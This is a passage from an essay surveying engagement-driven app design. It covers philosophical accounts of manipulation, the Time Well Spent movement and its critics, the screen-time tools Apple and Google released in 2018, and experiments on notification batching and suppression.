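For the same reason, the trap is poor evidence of manipulation. Nobody has to mislead these students or bypass their judgment, because they understand their situation very well. A company can still strengthen the trap, since it gains customers by making life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and his co-authors give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. A streak shared by two friends works similarly, because whoever stops also ends the other's streak.

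### Hidden influence and careless influence

Even if engagement optimisation leads to overuse, whether it manipulates people depends on what manipulation is. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the most influential account in writing about technology, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion openly offers people reasons and coercion openly removes their acceptable options, but manipulation interferes with the decision itself. On this account, the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, because people who have acted on hidden influence cannot be sure that their reasons were their own.

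An app that worked out when a user felt lonely and timed its notifications to those moments would meet this definition if the user didn't know about the timing. Autoplay fits the definition less clearly, because the countdown to the next episode is on the screen and most viewers know why it is there.

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In one of his examples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The guilt trip is obvious, but she cancels. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim saw through it. Whether a car salesman's trick was manipulative would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might conclude that they should educate customers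 and leave the salesman alone. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that the father is applying ordinary pressure, which his daughter can recognise and resist. That is a fair reply about the father, but it doesn't answer the objection about the salesman.

Klenk instead argues that people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do something and do not care whether their method shows that person a reason to do it. For example, a messaging app's notification that a friend has written gives the user a reason to look. If the company would have sent the notification regardless of that reason, because it raises daily use, the notification is manipulative on this account even if everyone knows the company's motive. Klenk first called such influence careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now calls it indifferent, because "careless" suggested laziness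 and many manipulators plan with great care.

The two accounts agree about some familiar designs and disagree about others. Pulling down an inbox to refresh it is harmless under both if the app simply fetches whatever has arrived. If the app secretly held back likes to release them in a burst, that would be manipulation under both. A streak hides nothing, so for Susser and his co-authors it is not manipulation unless users fail to grasp what it does to them. For Klenk, it depends on why the designers chose it. In a language course, a streak may remind learners that regular practice works, which is a reason to practise. It is hard to see what reason a streak shows two teenagers who send each other blank photos to keep it going. Autoplay is visible, so it falls outside the definition used by Susser and his co-authors, but it meets Klenk's if the company adopted it only to increase viewing.

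Gripping novels are a hard case for anyone who wants to condemn design for engagement. When every chapter ends on a cliffhanger, a reader may stay up until three in the morning to finish the book and regret it the next day. Readers know what a cliffhanger is, so the influence is not hidden. On Klenk's view, suspense that draws readers into a good story gives them a reason to go on, but a writer who would use any trick that sold books is acting manipulatively. Klenk accepts that his definition covers much ordinary commerce, but insists that manipulative conduct is not necessarily wrong.

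If manipulation has to be hidden, it is plausibly a wrong, but most of the features that critics complain about are not manipulation. If indifference to people's reasons is enough, a large part of engagement optimisation is manipulation, but so is a lot of harmless salesmanship, and critics still have to explain what is wrong with the feed in particular. The differences between the feed and a novel explain this better than the label "manipulation" does. A novel ends, it is the same for every reader, and its author cannot watch where each reader's attention flags and rewrite the next page.

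In *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief on a proposed European law, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) also prefer not to judge such services one decision at a time, because they argue that the harm is structural. A service built to extract time and money wears users down over months and gradually changes what they aim for, even if no single choice involves a trick. Inspecting one feature at a time could easily miss this harm, which would also be difficult to prove because people's aims change for many reasons.

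### Whether an algorithm can manipulate

A ranking formula can show lonely people more of the videos they linger over, even if nothing in the system represents loneliness. Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentional, so on their account the formula cannot manipulate anyone, because it has no intentions, but a company can use it to manipulate people. A company can say that it exploited loneliness unknowingly and unintentionally only until an employee looks into why the videos are doing so well. If the company learns the reason and keeps the ranking as it is, it is exploiting loneliness on purpose.

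Klenk at first wrote that most machines could not grasp causes, let alone reasons, and so might be unable to aim at showing anyone a reason. That would seem to make nearly all influence by machines manipulative, including a bus app's advice to leave now. Most people would not accept that conclusion. His claim is also less true of current language models, which can set out reasons at length, than of the systems he had in mind. In a later post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, the important category is influence that is not accidental. A feed's effect on viewing time fits that category well, because the company keeps whichever version produces more viewing.

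### Whether users are wronged, and who should act

James Williams, who left Google to do research at Oxford, argues on different grounds that the attention economy wrongs people. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), he compares many apps to a satnav that keeps taking people to the wrong place. They would throw it away, however clever it was, because its job is to take them where they want to go. Nobody, he says, wakes up hoping to spend as long as possible on social media, yet many apps steer people towards doing so. He argues that distraction can damage three things: the ability to do what one is trying to do now, the ability to live by one's longer-term goals, and the capacity for reflection needed to have such goals at all.

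An advantage of Williams's test is that it does not depend on secrecy. Novels pass it because most readers want to be absorbed, and streaks pass it for learners who want to learn. The test is less helpful when people's goals are vague. Someone who opens a video app just to be amused, and is amused for forty minutes, has not been led away from their goal, and it would be presumptuous to tell them otherwise. The evidence that Williams describes a real problem is strongest for interference with what people are trying to do now, where the Phone Dashboard experiment found improvements in concentration. The claim that design also damages the capacity to form goals is mostly conjecture.

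In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham judge the attention economy as a whole rather than any one design. A noxious market is one that breaches the moral limits of buying and selling. They ask whether the market tends to cause extreme harm and whether it depends on weaknesses in its participants' agency, and they conclude that it does badly on both counts. The experiments support them on agency, at least for a large minority of users, but lend little support to a claim of extreme harm to the average adult, though serious harm to a few could be missed in an average.

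Nir Eyal openly uses the word manipulation. In *Hooked*, he gives designers a "manipulation matrix" with two questions: would they use the product themselves, and does it materially improve people's lives? He thinks designers who can answer yes to both have nothing to be ashamed of. In *Indistractable* (2019), written for users, he argues that distraction usually starts with the urge to escape an uncomfortable feeling, and that people can learn to handle the feeling, plan their time, switch off notifications and make binding commitments in advance. He accepts that some people are truly addicted and that companies owe them help, but he thinks telling everyone else they are powerless makes them less likely to try to manage their distraction.

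The limits in the Phone Dashboard experiment were pacts of this kind, and they worked, which is good evidence for Eyal's argument. Participants in the control group also predicted their future use fairly well, underestimating it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. But the economists guided participants through using the limits, and they had to build the tool themselves because people could override the phones' built-in limits with a tap. Allcott and his co-authors note that few people use the limits that phones and platforms already offer, partly because companies bury them in settings menus.

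Eyal's advice also assumes that the users' problem is their own distraction. A student who masters every technique in his book and leaves TikTok will still be the only one of her friends who isn't there. She would need her friends to leave too, and she can't make that happen through self-discipline.

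## Time Well Spent and the screen-time tools of 2018

Harris left Google around the start of 2016 and took his case to the public under the name Time Well Spent. He wanted companies to judge a product by whether people thought their hours with it had been worthwhile. Bosker's profile of November 2016, reposted as The Atlantic's *Your Brain Is Being Hacked* (2018), made him well known. It also showed that he was Time Well Spent's only employee and paid for it himself. He compared the project to the organic-food movement and called for new design standards, certification and a "Hippocratic oath" for people who make software. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company already focused on the quality of people's experience rather than the time they spent, and surveyed users every day to check.

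Some of the campaign's evidence was poor. Harris called feeds a "bottomless bowl", after a study in which people ate 73 per cent more soup from bowls that secretly refilled. The study came from Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell. The university later found that he had committed academic misconduct, and journals retracted more than a dozen of his papers, so the figure deserves little trust. Harris also told PBS NewsHour that Twitter made users wait two or three seconds for new notifications, which built anticipation as a slot machine does. He gave no evidence that the wait was deliberate, and a slow connection could cause the same delay.

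Harris's April 2017 TED talk, *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day*, reached millions. He asked the audience to picture a control room where a hundred people at dials shape the thoughts of a billion others. He used autoplay to explain the race for attention. In his example, YouTube starts the next video automatically, Netflix loses viewing time and does the same, and then Facebook has to follow. The sequence is an illustration, since any of the companies could have started the race. Netflix introduced autoplay first, in 2012, and YouTube made it standard only in 2015, after Facebook had begun playing videos automatically in its feed.

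Harris also argued that persuasion is ethical only if the persuader's goals match those of the person being persuaded. When TED's Chris Anderson objected that people might simply find the material interesting, Harris answered that even a perfect next video would keep someone up too late, and he wanted YouTube to take sleep into account.

The same month, in CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), the consultant Gabe Zichermann gave the industry's usual answer. He said fitness trackers use the same techniques to get people exercising, and that asking companies "to be less good at what they do" was ridiculous. Another guest, Ramsay Brown, ran Dopamine Labs, a start-up that sold code for timing rewards in apps. Brown said Instagram held back likes to deliver them in a burst, but he did not work there and offered no proof.

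### What the other insiders said

In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, gave the most damaging account of what the designers had intended. In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he recalled that the builders of such apps had asked how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Their answer was to give users "a little dopamine hit" whenever someone liked or commented on a post. Parker said that he, Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram's Kevin Systrom had all understood that they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, and did it anyway. But he stopped being president in 2005, about four years before Facebook had a like button and five before Instagram existed. He therefore cannot have been recalling a plan for likes made while he was president, though he may well know what the founders came to think.

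Some of the people who built these features say they did not intend to hook users. Justin Rosenstein stayed up all night coding the prototype of the like button, which he meant as an easy way to "send little bits of positivity", according to *'Our minds can be hijacked'* (Lewis, 2017). Use of Facebook soared and other companies copied the button. Rosenstein now calls likes "bright dings of pseudo-pleasure", and had his assistant lock his new iPhone so that he could not download apps. Leah Pearlman, who announced the button in 2009, hired someone to look after her Facebook page so that she would not have to see it. Loren Brichter invented the pull-to-refresh gesture because the screen had no room for a refresh button. He accepts the comparison with a slot machine but says he never intended one. Chris Marcellino, who worked on Apple's push notifications, told Lewis that "at no point was I sitting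 there thinking: let's hook people".

Aza Raskin designed infinite scroll in 2006, while working for a user-interface consultancy. Twenty years later, in NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation*, he recalled recommending it to Twitter and Google as a more efficient way to browse. By 2018 he felt guilty about it. In a BBC report that Citi Newsroom reposted, Raskin said that companies were sprinkling "behavioural cocaine" over their interfaces, because a higher stock price or the next round of funding depended on how much time people spent using them. Facebook replied that wanting something to be addictive never entered into its design process. *The myth of social-media addiction* (Dinsmore, 2018) responded that any such company would naturally try to keep people online, and that this does not make its products addictive.

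Rosenstein, Brichter and Raskin can be sincere about their intentions and Harris's account can still be true. He told Lewis that companies had never deliberately set out to make their products addictive. Companies tried things and kept what held people's attention. A friend at Facebook told Harris that its notification icon was originally blue, and that people ignored it until the company made it red. The story is second-hand, but it describes routine testing.

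Chamath Palihapitiya, who had run the growth of Facebook's user base, told an audience at Stanford's business school in November 2017 that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that "short-term, dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. Much of his case, however, concerned something other than these loops. His main example in Meyer (2017), *Facebook Is 'Ripping Apart' Society, Former Executive Warns*, is a rumour forwarded on the messaging service WhatsApp that led to the lynching of seven people in India. Facebook answered that he had left six years earlier, when it was a very different company. Two days later Palihapitiya called Facebook "a force for good in the world", as Business Insider's *Former Facebook exec* reported, though he still spoke of unintended consequences.

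Former employees are useful witnesses to what a company measured and rewarded, but they have no special knowledge of how a feature affects the average user. On Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, Raskin estimates that scrolling wastes half a million human lifetimes every month, or about 350 billion hours if a lifetime is 80 years. To reach that total, five billion people would each have to waste about two hours and twenty minutes a day. That is roughly the average that surveys give for all social media use, so Raskin's estimate holds only if all of that time is wasted.

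### The Center for Humane Technology

Harris, Raskin and others turned the slogan into an organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, in February 2018. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, also helped lead it. The Center's first campaign, Truth About Tech, was run with the children's media charity Common Sense Media and aimed at 55,000 American public schools. Marketing Dive reported a budget of $7 million, plus $50 million in donated media and airtime from companies including Comcast and DirecTV, whose television services compete with phones for people's time.

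The argument changed when the focus moved to children. Harris's slides had been about adults losing time they meant to spend otherwise, whereas Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018) warned of depression and suicidal thoughts. It cited the psychologist Jean Twenge's finding that eighth-graders who used social media heavily were 56 per cent more likely to say they were unhappy. Unhappy children may also use their phones more, so this correlation does not show which came first. The campaign promised design standards for the industry and "an aggressive policy agenda for regulation", which went further than asking designers to take an oath.

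By then Zuckerberg had adopted the slogan for Facebook, "or perhaps coopted" it, in the words of notes for the podcast The Gray Area.

The campaign reached its largest audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary featuring Harris, Raskin and Rosenstein that Netflix released in September 2020. Between the interviews, actors play a family whose teenage son cannot stop using his phone, while three men in a control room choose what to show him next. The control room, an image from Harris's TED talk, makes the software easy to understand. It also suggests that someone is studying the boy and wants to keep him there, whereas a real ranking system relies on predicted clicks and views. Facebook complained that the film buried its substance in sensationalism.

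### What Apple and Google built

According to Longreads (2017), Harris called for regulation in a summer 2017 interview with WIRED and urged Apple to act as something like a government for the attention economy. Google announced its Digital Wellbeing tools in May 2018, and Apple followed with Screen Time on 4 June. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) and Google's description of its tools describe the main features.

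| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Time in each app, notifications, how often the user picks up the phone | Time in each app, notifications, how often the user unlocks the phone |
| App limits | A notice when the time is about to run out | A nudge near the limit, after which the app stops working |
| Bedtime | A dimmed screen with notifications hidden until morning | A screen that fades to grey |
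| Notifications | Grouped alerts, and suggestions for silencing some | An optional daily digest for YouTube |
| Children | Limits and blocked hours that parents set from their own phone | Limits that parents set through the Family Link app |

In BuzzFeed News' *Google Wants To Help You With Your Phone Addiction*, Sameer Samat, Google's vice-president for Android, said a grey screen was "way less stimulating for the brain". Google describes its app timers as stopping an app when time is up, "unless you cheat!"

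Adults had to find these tools, turn them on and choose their own limits. Those who did nothing got the same notifications as before. Inside the apps, feeds were still endless, and companies still ranked posts by predicted engagement. YouTube added an optional break reminder but still earned more when people watched longer. Thurrott's *Android 9 Pie Feature Focus* points out that the tools suited Apple and Google, since contented customers buy new phones and governments were complaining.

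Apple had blocked some screen-time apps from other developers. Brown's company also made an app called Space, which made users wait twelve seconds before any social media app opened. Brown told CBS News that Apple rejected it in January 2017 because it encouraged people to use their iPhones less. *The New York Times* found in 2019 that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular screen-time and parental-control apps. Apple said those apps used a technology that gave them too much access to people's devices.

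### Whether the tools reduce use

Google's *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* reported early results that app timers had helped people keep to their goals more than 90 per cent of the time, and that people who used the bedtime mode cut their nightly use by 27 per cent. Google gave no comparison group for either figure. A person who spends an hour a day on Instagram and sets a limit of two hours will meet the goal every day without changing anything. People who turn on a bedtime mode have often recently resolved to sleep more, and might have cut their use without it.

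Laura Zimmermann and Michael Sobolev ran a better test in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023). They assigned 112 people to turn their phones grey, set themselves time limits, or only track their use. Compared with tracking alone, greyscale cut screen time immediately, while time limits reduced it less and more slowly. Neither grades nor wellbeing improved. An earlier study, *True colors* (2020) by Alex Holte and Richard Ferraro, found that screen time fell by about 38 minutes a day among American students who switched to greyscale, but it lasted little more than a week. Greyscale makes photos and videos duller, which gives people a reason to turn the colour back on, and short studies will miss those who do so later.

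Limits can work better if they are harder to escape, as most of those in "Digital Addiction" were. In 2023 TikTok introduced a much weaker one, a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who then had to enter a passcode to keep watching. Kentucky's attorney general later sued the company, and in October 2024 Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read passages of the complaint that the state had meant to black out. According to those passages, teenagers' daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4 per cent, in TikTok's own test. TikTok had planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". The company said that the complaint quoted selectively from outdated documents.

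A default reaches everyone, as Harris had wanted in 2013, but this one achieved almost nothing because teenagers could dismiss it in seconds and were in the middle of a feed when it appeared. The European Commission has since made a similar criticism of TikTok's tools. Many younger children already struggle to stop, so a reminder that an hour has passed gives them little new information. In research that Michigan Public (2026) reported, around 16 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they had tried to use social media less and failed.

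The app one sec intervenes earlier, before the feed appears. When someone taps Instagram, for example, one sec makes them wait for a breath, shows how often they have recently tried to open the app, and asks whether they still want to. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), by David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, followed 280 users for six weeks. Users decided not to continue in 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app. By the sixth week they were also making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first, and the two effects together cut actual openings by 57 per cent.

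These large numbers come from a favourable setting. The users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, there was no control group, and Riedel is the app's developer. The study counted how often people opened apps, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time. The researchers also ran an experiment with 500 people to test which part of the design mattered. The option to back out of opening the app had the largest effect, the delay also helped, and the message urging reflection had no detectable effect.

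That finding helps explain an apparent contradiction in the campaign's claims. Harris thought that a wait of two or three seconds drew people into Twitter, but Brown built a wait to keep them out, and Raskin says he broke his own scrolling habit with software that added some friction. Raskin told NPR in 2026 that he recommended slower feeds, which he compared to speed bumps, and pages that require a click to load more. A pause may well build anticipation if it leads only to the reward, but one that offers an exit lets people decide whether to continue.

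More recent trials have tested stronger measures. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Noah Castelo and colleagues had participants block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and texts. Average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, and attention and wellbeing improved, although many participants did not keep the block on throughout. In *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health* (2025), Christoph Pieh and colleagues asked students to stay under two hours a day for three weeks. The students' symptoms of depression and stress eased, but their screen time rose again soon after the trial ended. Both trials show that adults who volunteer can cut their use a great deal for a few weeks, but the findings may not apply to teenagers whose parents or government impose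 a limit. In March 2026, the British government announced a trial of bans, digital curfews and app time limits in the homes of 300 teenagers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The move to combat addictive design features signals increased liability* (2026).

### Critics of the movement

*Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself*, which Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel published in *The Guardian* in May 2018, gave reasons to expect little from that year's tools. They argued that "humane technology" treats the problem as bad design that better designers can fix, and so leaves the same few companies in charge. They also explained how Facebook could profit from the slogan. If people spend less time on a site but each minute is worth more to advertisers, the company can give up some hours without losing revenue. Tarnoff and Weigel rejected the idea of a fixed human nature that technology should respect, because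 people have always changed along with their tools. They thought the important question was who decides how the tools develop, and they wanted workers and the public to have that power.

This criticism is persuasive about the oath and the screen-time tools, but less fair to the Center, which had promised three months earlier to lobby for regulation. Public control also does not settle how a feed should be designed. A publicly owned video service would still have to decide whether to play the next video automatically.

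Maria Farrell, a writer on technology policy, was more concerned with who gets a hearing. In *The Prodigal Techbro* (2020), she compared reformed tech executives to the prodigal son. He had lost everything before he came home, but the executives keep their money and connections, and the public rewards them for their change of heart. Meanwhile, activists who had warned about the same companies for years, often to their own detriment, remain short of funds and attention. Farrell wanted the insiders to reckon with what they had done and make room for others, not to stay silent. One reply is that some insiders know things that outsiders could not. Raskin, for example, later testified in New Mexico's case against Meta. That is a reason to listen to insiders about how companies work, but not to treat them as the best judges of what should replace the feed.

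Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, doubted the warnings. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts as warnings. For example, a company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, and a critic accepts the claim and presents it as a danger. *The Social Dilemma* was one of his examples. Ramsay Brown fits the description even better, since he warned television viewers about code that controls the brain while selling such code to other companies.

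Vinsel's objection applies to Harris when he talks of hijacked minds and of controlling what a billion people think, because the measured effects are more modest. But much of Harris's original complaint holds without the exaggeration, since companies can get people to spend another ten minutes of the evening on their products without controlling anyone's mind.

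## Experiments with fewer notifications

Harris's most concrete request in 2013 was that Google interrupt people less often and group the remaining notifications into digests by default. This is easier to test than most ideas in his presentation, because an app can hold back alerts for some people and deliver them as usual to others. Several research teams have since tested it with a few dozen or a few hundred volunteers. Companies have run much larger tests, mainly to find out how many notifications bring people back to an app.

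### How an app decides what to send

Some notifications tell a user that a friend has written, but many others promote a post that software has picked because the user might like it. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter chose these posts and decided whether to send them. The system periodically went through all its users. For each user who had not reached a daily limit, it ranked the available tweets and chose one. A model then estimated the chance that the user would open a notification about that tweet, and the system sent it if the chance was above a threshold. Engineers had used A/B tests to set a different threshold for each of six types of user.

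A system that considered only the next tap would have no threshold and would always send. Someone may open even a dull notification, whereas nobody can open one that never arrives. The harm comes later, if people learn to ignore the app's alerts or switch them off. O'Brien and his co-authors built a model that takes some of this into account, and a simplified version needs only three quantities:

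- *p* is the chance that the user opens this notification.
- *a* is the number of extra notifications the user will open in future if this one proves worth opening.
- *b* is the number of future opens the app loses if the user ignores it.

Sending is worthwhile when *p*(1 + *a*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which means:

*p* > *b* / (1 + *a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.05 (invented figures), the app should send a notification only when the chance that the user opens it is above about 4.3 per cent. A test that ends before people have changed their habits will measure *b* as roughly zero. That lowers the threshold to roughly zero, so sending every notification looks best.

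In Twitter's records, people who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely to open the next. Some of that may be coincidence, since a person who opens notifications only at weekends will ignore a run of them every week. The engineers therefore tried several assumptions about how much of the pattern was causal and compared the resulting rules with the old thresholds for 33 days.

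| Rule | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold, old daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| No threshold, daily limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| New rule, 20% of the pattern causal | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| New rule, 40% causal | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| New rule, 60% causal | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues preferred the third rule, which sent fewer notifications than the old system and still gained a few daily users. But Twitter got the most daily users by sending a quarter more notifications, so a company that judged the test by daily users alone would have sent more. Even after 33 days, the number of people who kept notifications on had not detectably fallen.

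A company that sends notifications to the people most likely to tap them can also misjudge what the notifications achieve. Meta (2022) found that its model was sending many of Instagram's daily digests of stories to people who would have opened the app anyway. Its engineers randomly dropped half the digests and trained a new model on the difference, to estimate how much a digest raised a particular person's chance of being active. In an invented example, a digest raises a heavy user's chance from 98 to 99 per cent and an occasional user's from 40 to 46. The occasional user gets the digest, even if the heavy user is more likely to tap it. Meta reported that it sent substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement.

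This spares people who are already on Instagram all day. It also directs the reminders at people who would otherwise stay away, who could easily include those trying to use Instagram less.

A later change, described in Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), lowers a notification's score if it resembles one the user recently received. For example, the score of a notification about a friend's post might drop from 0.10 to 0.06 if the last notification was about the same friend. Meta says that daily volume fell significantly and that people tapped a larger share of the notifications they received. Part of that second result comes simply from leaving out the notifications people were least likely to tap. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a user will turn off push notifications among the system's predictions, so the company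 does account for some of the later effects of annoying people.

### Trials of batching and silence

The closest test of Harris's digests is *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited Android users in India through an online marketplace for small jobs and analysed results from 237 of them. After a week of normal use, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages. The averages below come from daily and weekly surveys, except phone unlocks, which the phones recorded. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from usual delivery.

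| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | **2.08** | 2.59 |
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | **2.42** | 2.94 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | **3.17** |
| Sense of missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | **3.62** | **3.47** |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | **37** | 46 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day made people more attentive and less stressed, and they felt more productive. Hourly batches had almost no effect except to make people feel less interrupted. People who got no notifications were more anxious than those with normal delivery and no more attentive.

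These results support Harris's case for batching, but not his hope that people could disconnect without fear of missing something important. People who got three batches a day worried about this more than those with normal delivery. The app delayed all notifications alike, so people could not be sure that an urgent message would reach them in time. Batching also did not change how much people felt they overused their phones, and the researchers had no reliable record of total phone time.

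The benefits also need confirming. Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on more than two dozen measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so chance may account for some of the differences. They left out another 108 people who had answered too few surveys. When asked some weeks later what had changed, participants reported no awareness of the benefits. Fitz and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that expectations did not produce the results, but it also suggests that few people would notice enough improvement to keep such a setting on.

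A smaller, earlier experiment had found mixed effects from turning off all notifications. For *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2016) had 30 volunteers switch off alerts on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with a normal one. The researchers had planned a whole week, but too many people refused. Without alerts, participants felt less distracted and more productive, but they also felt less connected to their friends and worried more about missing notifications. Their stress did not change significantly. Twelve said they had checked their devices more often than usual. One participant missed a group chat arranging when to sign a birthday card, and another spent the afternoon with phone in hand after a friend got angry about an unanswered message.

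Much of this anxiety comes from other people's expectations, which no setting on one person's phone can change. In Pielot and Rello's initial survey, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that others expected them to reply promptly. Someone who answers messages three times a day seems slow only because everyone else replies sooner, a problem similar to that of a student who is the only one to leave TikTok. Google's wellbeing research found that people also felt anxious when a flat battery or a phone left at home cut them off.

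The largest later trial, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), casts doubt on the assumption that notifications keep people on their phones. It randomly assigned some of its 205 participants to turn off notifications for a week while software logged their behaviour. They checked their phones as often as the comparison group and spent as long on them, and their productivity and distraction did not change. They felt that their checking was less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out. An observational study of 138 iPhone users, described by Penn State, linked silenced phones to more checking. This evidence is weaker because people who already check too much may be more likely to silence their phones.

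This is compatible with Twitter's experience that more notifications brought more daily users. Twitter was measuring changes of half a per cent or less, which a trial of 205 people could not detect. An alert may also draw someone to Twitter who would otherwise have opened another app, which would give Twitter a visit without changing the person's screen time.

Notifications can interrupt people without adding to their screen time. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 180 students named the colour of printed words while alerts appeared on the screen. One alert slowed them for about seven seconds, and the effect was greatest when they believed the message was their own. The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average, which at seven seconds each would add up to about twelve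 minutes of slower thinking. But everyday alerts may not have the same effect, and they don't always arrive while people are concentrating.

In *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression*, Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 students to block notifications during about half of their programming homework assignments. They counted any gap of five minutes without typing as a break. Students took about 19 per cent fewer breaks with notifications blocked, though 8 of the 22 showed no change or took more. Their breaks were just as long. The method may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers counted notifications as blocked only while their app was on the screen or the phone was locked. A student who stopped work to use the phone would therefore usually have left the blocked condition.

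### Facebook's year-long test

A small trial cannot show how sending fewer notifications affects a company over time, but Facebook ran a test for more than a year. It filtered some users' notifications so that they received only relevant ones. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result from a 2022 post by Meta's analysts, but does not give the size of either change. A likely explanation, as in Twitter's model, is that people pay more attention to alerts when most are worth reading.

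A test of the usual length might have ended while use was still down, and the result would have counted against the filter. Even when a short test gets the direction right, it can miss much of the effect. Participants in the workshop behind the paper said that a change to a social media feed takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily users.

However, short tests usually show an effect in the same direction as longer ones. The workshop's 26 specialists, from 15 platforms and four universities, largely agreed that reversals are rare and get too much attention because they are interesting. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to the quality or relevance of content among the exceptions, and Facebook's filter was one such change. Pinterest's experiment with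 badges, the small markers that show something is waiting, followed the more common pattern. The badges raised daily users by 7 per cent soon after the test began and still raised them by 2.5 per cent in the long run.

### What restraint costs a company

Harris's argument that companies could not stop exploiting people's weaknesses without sacrificing growth is too strong for notifications. A company that sends too many may lose permission to send any, a risk it does not run by switching on autoplay. It therefore has a reason to hold back whatever its rivals do. Where sending fewer notifications did reduce use, the loss was small. Twitter's deepest cut removed 13 per cent of notifications and reduced daily users by about a third of one per cent.

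Some of the damage from excessive notifications still falls on other companies, because a person annoyed by one shopping app may silence the whole phone. Excessive notifications fit Harris's tragedy of the commons better than autoplay does, since all the companies would benefit if each sent fewer.

Companies also have less reason than their users to cut notifications. A company benefits from dropping notifications that people ignore, but not from dropping one that reliably gets people to open the app at midnight, even if they later wish they had gone to sleep. The results from Twitter and Facebook measure use, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that opening a notification does not guarantee that anyone got value from it. A filter that increases the time people spend on Facebook over a year fails anyone who wants to spend less time there. These tests show that a company can interrupt people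 less and still keep their attention, which achieves only half of what Harris wanted.

### Summaries and focus modes

Phone makers can limit every app at once, as Harris had pointed out. In 2021 Apple added a scheduled summary to the iPhone, which holds back notifications from chosen apps and delivers them together at set times. This resembles the batching that Fitz and his colleagues tested, but calls and direct messages still arrive immediately. Developers can also mark an alert as time-sensitive so that it skips the summary. This handles urgent messages better than batching everything, but it relies on the sender to say what is urgent.

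Focus modes limit interruptions based on the user's activity rather than the time of day. On an iPhone, a user can allow only certain people and apps to interrupt during work or sleep. Android's version, which Google introduced in 2019, pauses the apps a user finds distracting until the user turns the mode off.

Both kinds of control work only if people set them up. There is little public evidence on how many do, and the available figures concern older settings. Pielot and Rello cite research in which only about 10 per cent of people used finer controls, such as changing notifications for individual apps. Controls over what appears in a feed also tend to be little used, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *Phone Use While Programming*, an earlier study by some of Eddington's co-authors, notes that many people avoid Do Not Disturb because they regard notifications as an indispensable connection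 to other people and to news. Laws in some American states limit night-time notifications sent to minors without relying on a teenager to change a setting.

Trying a day without alerts may persuade some people to use the controls they already have. Thirteen of Pielot and Rello's 30 volunteers said afterwards that they would use Do Not Disturb or something similar in future. Two years later, 60 per cent of those who had planned to use it more were still doing so, according to *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, a post on Think Big, the blog of Pielot's employer, Telefónica. The volunteers had chosen to go a day without alerts, so they were probably easier to persuade than most people.

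## YouTube's watch-time goal and Guillaume Chaslot's criticism

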